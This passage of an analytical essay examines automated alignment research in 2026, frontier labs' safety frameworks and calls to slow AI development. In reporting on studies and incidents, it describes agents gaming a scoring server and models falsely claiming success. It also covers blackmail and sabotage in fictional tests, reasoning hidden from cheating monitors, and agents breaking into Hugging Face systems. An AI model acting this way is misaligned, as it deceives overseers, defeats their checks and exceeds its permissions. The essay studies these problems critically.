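- The results will arrive in time for developers to use them.

### The April 2026 experiment

Anthropic published an early test of the first premise in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for people, and the stronger model for future models that are smarter than people.

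Both were small open models, and the student was about eight times the teacher's size. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. The researchers scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it learns from correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that reaches 70 per cent by learning only from the teacher's answers has a PGR of 0.5.

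Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR. They reached 0.97, and their work cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

People had chosen the problem, prepared the data and written the scoring rule. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. A fixed workflow also hurt the agents' performance because it kept them from trying a small test before committing to a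 large one.

The comparison with the two researchers unfairly favors the agents. Assuming eight-hour days, the researchers had about 110 hours in total, and they were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents had about seven times as long and could submit unlimited answers for scoring.

Some agents also cheated by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

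### What did not transfer

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested in production. The method uses the student model's judgments to correct the teacher's labels, and on production data those judgments were too weak a signal to help. The researchers suspect they elicited the judgments poorly, since they tried only one simple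 way of doing so.

The failed trial shows that the agents were maximising something narrower than what Anthropic wanted, because they found what worked for two small models and a particular dataset. It was only one trial of one idea, so it doesn't show that automated research can't help to align frontier models. The search was also fast because each training run on the small models took less than two hours. A company that had to repeat the search on a frontier model would lose much of that speed. The 97 per cent is therefore good evidence that agents can search quickly when attempts take little compute and can be scored, but it is a poor guide to how much faster Anthropic can align Claude.

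### Safety problems that have a score

A follow-up in August had more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents had three to five benchmarks to improve for each problem, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

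The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. They also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

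The fixes may have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost capabilities passed these methods because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In the trial closest to the companies' plans, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for the idea that each generation can help align the next, but Sonnet 5 had optimised for that same audit, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

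Another version of the study has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The evidence supports that narrower claim well. AI can already speed up safety research on problems that people know about and can measure.

### Computing power and attention

Cheap agents relieve a shortage of alignment researchers. Wen and colleagues write that Anthropic has far more promising directions in alignment than people to pursue them. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. But once labour is cheap, the scarcer resource is computing power for experiments, which capabilities teams also want.

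Redwood Research's model calculates the speed of research from the speed of labour and the compute available for experiments. If AI makes labour four times as fast in both safety and capabilities research, but compute doubles only for the capabilities teams, then safety research goes a little over twice as fast and capabilities research about 2.9 times as fast. The company would then do about a quarter less safety research per unit of capabilities research than before.

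Outsiders can't tell whether this is happening at Anthropic, because the company dropped METR's planned check of how it divided its computing power. Anthropic acknowledges that companies will have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive pressure.

Researchers' attention may also run short. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. That work needs experienced people, who also have more to examine when agents produce more results.

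### Why alignment is harder to check

The most developed case against trusting the results is *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not.

Results in capabilities research are mostly easy to measure. A developer trains a model, runs a benchmark, adjusts the training and tries again. In alignment research, the developer wants to know whether a model would do serious harm if it could, but can't safely test this directly. The developer has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well they indicate the real danger, which people often do badly.

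Bowkis and colleagues expect serious errors even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, and so alert the model that it is being tested. Models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples.

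Sound studies can also add up to a false conclusion. Suppose ten studies each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if they share an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and all of them would miss the model if it were wrong, that chance is at least 10 per cent. Studies done by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, because the copies have the same training.

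Science usually corrects such errors through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because a developer might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous model. Their argument seems too strong for present systems, since OpenAI repaired its long-running model, but it applies fully to models so capable that a developer might not recover from the first serious failure.

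Many safety problems can in fact be scored, as the August study shows, and some capabilities research cannot, since broad real-world ability is also hard to test. Checking research can also be easier than producing it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them. They doubt that this will last, though, and expect agents to produce methods that are hard to verify if developers reward them only for results. They suggest also training agents to make their work legible.

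Anthropic hopes that better methods for supervising strong models with weak ones could eventually make it possible to train agents to judge fuzzy work. Bowkis and colleagues consider a similar route, in which agents learn on easier tasks and carry the skill over to harder ones. But nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without being able to judge the harder task. A developer could instead split a hard judgement into easier ones, but existing methods for combining the results don't deal well with assumptions that those judgements share.

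So the replies work best when a method only has to raise a score. People still have to do the fuzzy work of establishing that the score measures alignment.

### How far alignment training carries over

Anthropic's own experiments show that a good test score can be misleading. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values cut it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set cut it to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

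In another dataset of conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on this dataset matched the best test result with 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues think teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than demonstrating the behaviour alone.

An automated researcher that saw only the test score would have had little reason to prefer the second dataset. It might have delivered a model that passed the test but still misbehaved elsewhere, and the test would no longer have detected the problem. Chen and colleagues similarly found that when agents worked on only one benchmark, their fixes did not generalise. Using several benchmarks helped, but people have to know which ones to include.

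Results may also depend on what a model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical alignment training if they had previously been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

In December, Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier success, which came from experiments on older models. Some training carries over widely, but developers can't yet assume that a particular fix will.

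Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That could weaken one of the safeguards in the August study, a monitor that caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the monitor had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat. Cheating would be harder to catch in a model that could plan it without writing the plan out.

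### Equal speed-ups and the calendar

Even trustworthy results may come too late. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because harder failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. Their five agents could make about 150 attempts at a problem within two days because each attempt needed little training. If each attempt took three days, the same agents would need about 90 days to make as many.

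Suppose, more favourably, that AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally. Before the speedup, a step in capability takes twelve months, during which safety researchers complete 100 studies. Staff can read and discuss ten studies a month, and a regulator needs nine months to write a rule.

| Speed of both kinds of research | Length of a step | Safety studies per step | Studies staff can read per step | Steps while the regulator writes a rule |
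|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 12 months | 100 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 2 times | 6 months | 100 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 5 times | 2.4 months | 100 | 24 | 3.75 |
| 10 times | 1.2 months | 100 | 12 | 7.5 |

The ratio of safety to capabilities research stays the same. But at ten times the old pace, staff can read only 12 of the 100 studies before the next step, and the regulator's rule is more than seven steps out of date when it arrives. An agent could pick out the most important studies, but then people would have to trust its judgement.

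Some delays are deliberate. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't move an election earlier than the date a constitution sets. Making safety research a hundred times faster would not change the last two columns of the table either. Those would change only if people and institutions worked faster or capabilities research slowed down.

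## What the developers say they would do if progress speeds up

Slower capabilities research would give safety teams and institutions more time to deal with each step. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said they might slow down, but some of their statements are much firmer than others. In a commitment, a company says what it will do once some condition holds. In an expectation, it predicts what it will do. In a reserved freedom, it says it may act if it sees fit, which would be true even if it had said nothing.

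Even the commitments are fairly weak, because each company wrote its own safety framework, can rewrite it, and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, gives some of these promises legal force. The state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to follow the framework it publishes under the law. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But Anthropic keeps its framework for complying with such laws separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it could break the policy without breaking the law. SB 53 also does not limit how fast models may improve.

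### The three companies' rules compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | Models could replace all research staff, or automation has probably helped double the pace of progress | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | AI substantially speeds up progress, or could automate any research team's work |
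| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Google, by its own judgement |
| What must follow | Security projects, logging of AI development, alignment assessments, a Risk Report with outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A safety case review before release or large-scale internal use |
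| Slowing or stopping | Reserved freedom; an expectation if rivals verifiably do the same | Commitment at Critical; a general promise for systems it cannot safeguard | A possible response (2025 version) |
| Whether rivals' conduct matters | Yes | Yes, if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Yes (2025 version) |
| Who outside is told | The public and outside reviewers | The public | Governments, in serious cases (an aim in the 2025 version) |

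Only OpenAI requires a halt because of automated research.

### Anthropic's change of mind about pausing alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, which meant pausing if it could not.

Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, citing a collective action problem. Society faces the combined risk from every developer. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

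The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the research threshold, the two are far apart. Anthropic's own plan is to:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" projects in security, which Anthropic had launched by April;
- log all critical AI development;
- assess its models' alignment systematically;
- get its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than outsiders find through its bug bounty programmes;
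- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one outside review.

The recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue strongly that the model could not cause a catastrophe by acting on its own, and that neither a leading state nor malicious insiders could use or steal it to cause one. Protecting against insiders requires controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee this level of safety alone. Under its policy, it could therefore cross the threshold and continue development even if it failed to make the recommended argument.

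If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because rivals' models create similar dangers anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must still approve the Risk Report. If the level of risk across the industry is high, Anthropic must also publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder to take a dangerous decision quietly. Some of Anthropic's other commitments apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the industry recommendations.

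In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it considered this appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause. In June it went a little further, writing that if developers had a reliable way to check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic had asked only for the option of a global pause, although Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the June article as a call for one.

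A reasonable defence of the change is that a promise the company would drop under pressure could mislead governments into thinking they had a safeguard. But Anthropic gave up the promise before anything had tested it, and about eight months before METR judged that the company had plausibly crossed its research threshold.

### OpenAI's rule and Google DeepMind's discretion

OpenAI has the firmest rule, which is to halt at the Critical level. In September 2026, it also promised to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. This promise covers more dangers than the Critical rule, but it has no threshold, so it takes effect only when OpenAI concludes that a risk is unacceptable.

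OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because a rival must have released a dangerous system, not merely refused to pause.

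Google DeepMind has committed to the least. Since version 3.0 of its framework, it has planned to review a safety case before any large-scale internal use of a model that has reached one of its research thresholds, as it already did before releases. In the review, Google checks whether it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. The review does not require Google to slow the research that produced the model.

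In the February 2025 version of the framework, Google wrote that its response to a worrying model might involve pausing deployment or further development. It also wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and that it aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious, unresolved risk to public safety. All three statements leave the decision to Google. Its safety plan depends on safety research keeping up, but Google has not said what it would do if that research fell behind.

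### OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has interrupted frontier training on a large scale for safety reasons and published figures on the effects. In July 2026, its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026).

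The restrictions came in stages:

- **20 July.** After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It restored the service with significant additional restrictions, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.
- **The following weeks.** OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for experiments on Astra, its strongest forthcoming model, went to runs intended to test the new safeguards.
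- **7 August.** Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI moved work on the model into more secure environments.
- **18 August.** In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

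The pause covered only one kind of training on one group of models, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations to see how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, which gave that work some priority over capabilities research.

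OpenAI also decided who could stop a run. It aims for its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This process allows a much faster response than any rule based on the pace of research, because staff do not need to wait for a trend to emerge or for the leadership to meet. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

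#### Where the computing power went

In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. Other models' allocation rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI concluded that teams had partly switched to less restricted models, and colleagues reported the same.

These percentages imply that other models had been using almost three times as much computing power as Astra. If Astra had been using 100 units and the others 293, Astra lost about 59 units and the others gained about 50, so the total fell from 393 to 384, or by about 2 per cent.

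The restrictions therefore greatly reduced work on the most dangerous model but barely reduced total computation in the workloads OpenAI analysed. They succeeded if the aim was to contain Astra, but they might have done much less to slow research, because researchers can develop training methods on weaker models and later apply them to stronger ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened inside a company that wanted its restriction to work. The figures cover only one week and mainly reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much OpenAI's overall progress slowed.

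OpenAI paused because of a security incident and evidence of a cybersecurity capability, not because of a measurement of speed. It mentioned its rapid internal progress as an additional reason for urgency. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman described the decision as keeping a promise to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The same article reported that Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its August Risk Report.

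### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Four weeks after Anthropic said no pause was necessary, its chief executive called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also persuaded him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought every frontier company should act as though the incident had been its own.

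Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. By "pacing" he means that they should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm this. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
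3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the first is a commitment Anthropic can carry out by itself. It does not slow anything directly, but it could let outsiders check whether a company has slowed.

Altman said that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Hassabis agreed too. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's earlier argument that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions a petition to the US government from more than 1,000 AI workers. Agreement that the industry should slow down was therefore fairly broad by mid-September,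 but none of these statements specified by how much.

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is hard to fully reconcile with the company's June statement. If every frontier developer verifiably paused, authoritarian states would be pausing too, so that reason for calling a pause undesirable would no longer apply. The two positions are most consistent if Amodei thinks that such a pause would be acceptable but that nobody will be able to arrange it soon.

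### The competition problem

Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote in a passage quoted by ABC News that many safety researchers think their employers feel trapped. In their view, the companies can either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk "participating in enormous harm themselves".

Any developer can use this argument, including the least careful. If each company waits for the others to pause, all of them continue, even if all would prefer to stop together. Anthropic concedes that one company could pause immediately, but thinks this would mainly change who is in the lead. Anthropic may be underestimating what a leader could achieve, since a pause that hurt its own business would be strong evidence that it believed its own warnings. However, OpenAI's partial pause in July and August did not lead Anthropic to announce one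 of its own.

Proof that a rival has stopped might not be enough either. If two companies both prefer a joint pause to any other outcome, and each fears only that the other will cheat, reliable inspections would let them stop. But if each would rather take the lead while the other pauses, it would only use the inspections to learn when to race, so the agreement would need penalties as well. Anthropic says it expects to honour a joint pause, but it also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", so it presumably thinks that some developers would need more than proof that their rivals had stopped.

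Critics also doubt that companies should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. A slowdown that froze the companies' positions would benefit the leader. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports similar suspicions about the June article, which came days after the company confidentially filed to go public.

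That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is a bad idea. Pachocki also wanted one, and his company was behind. Amodei now asks for legislation that would let states set stricter rules and would not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only to shield itself from competition and liability would probably have asked for a weaker law.

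Amodei also argues that a leading company can raise its rivals' safety standards, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic could raise standards from second place, which Amodei concedes, and that Anthropic's own standards are still inadequate.

Willison (2026) quotes a different solution from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard argues that the frontier would then stay where it was. A rival could still use the model to overtake the leader, but it would then have to stop using its own best model for frontier research. Howard himself would rather open the technology up, but he thinks a company that wants to slow self-improvement ought to accept this restriction.

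### Verifying a joint slowdown

Anthropic says a credible pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each would also need to confirm that the others had stopped.

Agreements about AI are difficult to verify because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it uses have many other uses. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify agreements about complex technology, but says that such arrangements took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argues that the race can't slow down.

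An agreement that forbade reinforcement learning on models above a certain level might slow progress only slightly. A company could obey it exactly and, if its staff adapted as OpenAI's did, keep almost all its chips busy with other research. An agreement intended to slow progress would therefore have to cover total research computing power or specify how companies may use the chips it frees, a question OpenAI recommends discussing. Companies could devote those chips to safety research, for instance, but inspectors would then need to judge which experiments really served safety.

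Embedded evaluators could help with that judgement because they would see the work itself. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic planned to give them desks, access badges and company laptops, and by the end of November it had begun working with some. But they can examine only companies that let them in, and they can't find a secret project elsewhere. METR's experience at Anthropic also shows that evaluators may learn a great deal but be unable to publish their best evidence. In a joint slowdown, they would need permission to tell the other participants at least whether the company was keeping to the agreement.

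Competitors that agree to limit what they develop may also break antitrust law. According to ABC News, Amodei suggested that the US government could issue waivers. Waivers would make an agreement among American companies possible, but one with China would still need its own inspections. In November, Amodei praised the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline can only prevent misunderstandings and can't confirm that anyone has stopped training.

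### Whether a pause would come too late

Measuring an acceleration takes months, and negotiating a response would take longer. In *The Capitalist's Conscience*, Ojha warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI is building its own successors, the institutions needed to govern it will already be obsolete. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that innovation will take "literally seconds" instead of months. That is an exaggeration, since experiments and training runs take time, but a response could come too late even if progress is slower than that.

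Companies may not need to wait for evidence about the speed of progress before they act. OpenAI stopped part of its training because of an incident, and restricted Astra on preliminary evidence. But a developer that waits for an incident is relying on the first one being small enough for the world to recover from. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, similar agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

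An early pause could also waste time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good argument about safety experiments, but it applies less well to laws and inspections, which governments could have started developing in 2023 without better models.

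#### A waiting period

A rule that always applies works even if nobody detects an acceleration in time. In his November essay, Amodei calls for a legal "speed limit" to prevent full self-improvement: a waiting period before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

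A fixed wait before staff can use a new model has a larger relative effect as research speeds up. Suppose each new model makes research twice as fast as the previous one did, and staff keep using the old model during the wait. A 14-day wait then delays the next model by one week. If that model would otherwise take 26 weeks, it takes 27, and if it would take five, it takes six. A 60-day wait would stretch those five weeks to a little over nine. With a 90-day wait, staff using the old model would finish the work in ten weeks, before the wait ended.

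Fourteen days is about as long as METR's quick check of Mythos 5.1 took, but less than half the time Anthropic once hoped a full assessment would take, which was about a month. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a full assessment and, closer to 90 days, for an outside review on Anthropic's current timetable.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that the dangerous stage is six generations of Claude away. Six waits of 14 days make twelve weeks, and the delay to pre-training brings the total to about eighteen. That total overstates the time gained, because research continues with older models, and it is far less than the extra year or two Amodei had asked for in September. Amodei calls the wait "a first small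 step" and an experiment. The larger delays he wants would have to come from legislation or agreements with other companies.

The rule would help safety researchers even if it slowed research only slightly. It applies only to research aimed at improving future models' capabilities, so safety researchers can use a new model from the first day. If new models came six weeks apart, including the wait, safety teams would have the newest model to themselves for a third of the time.
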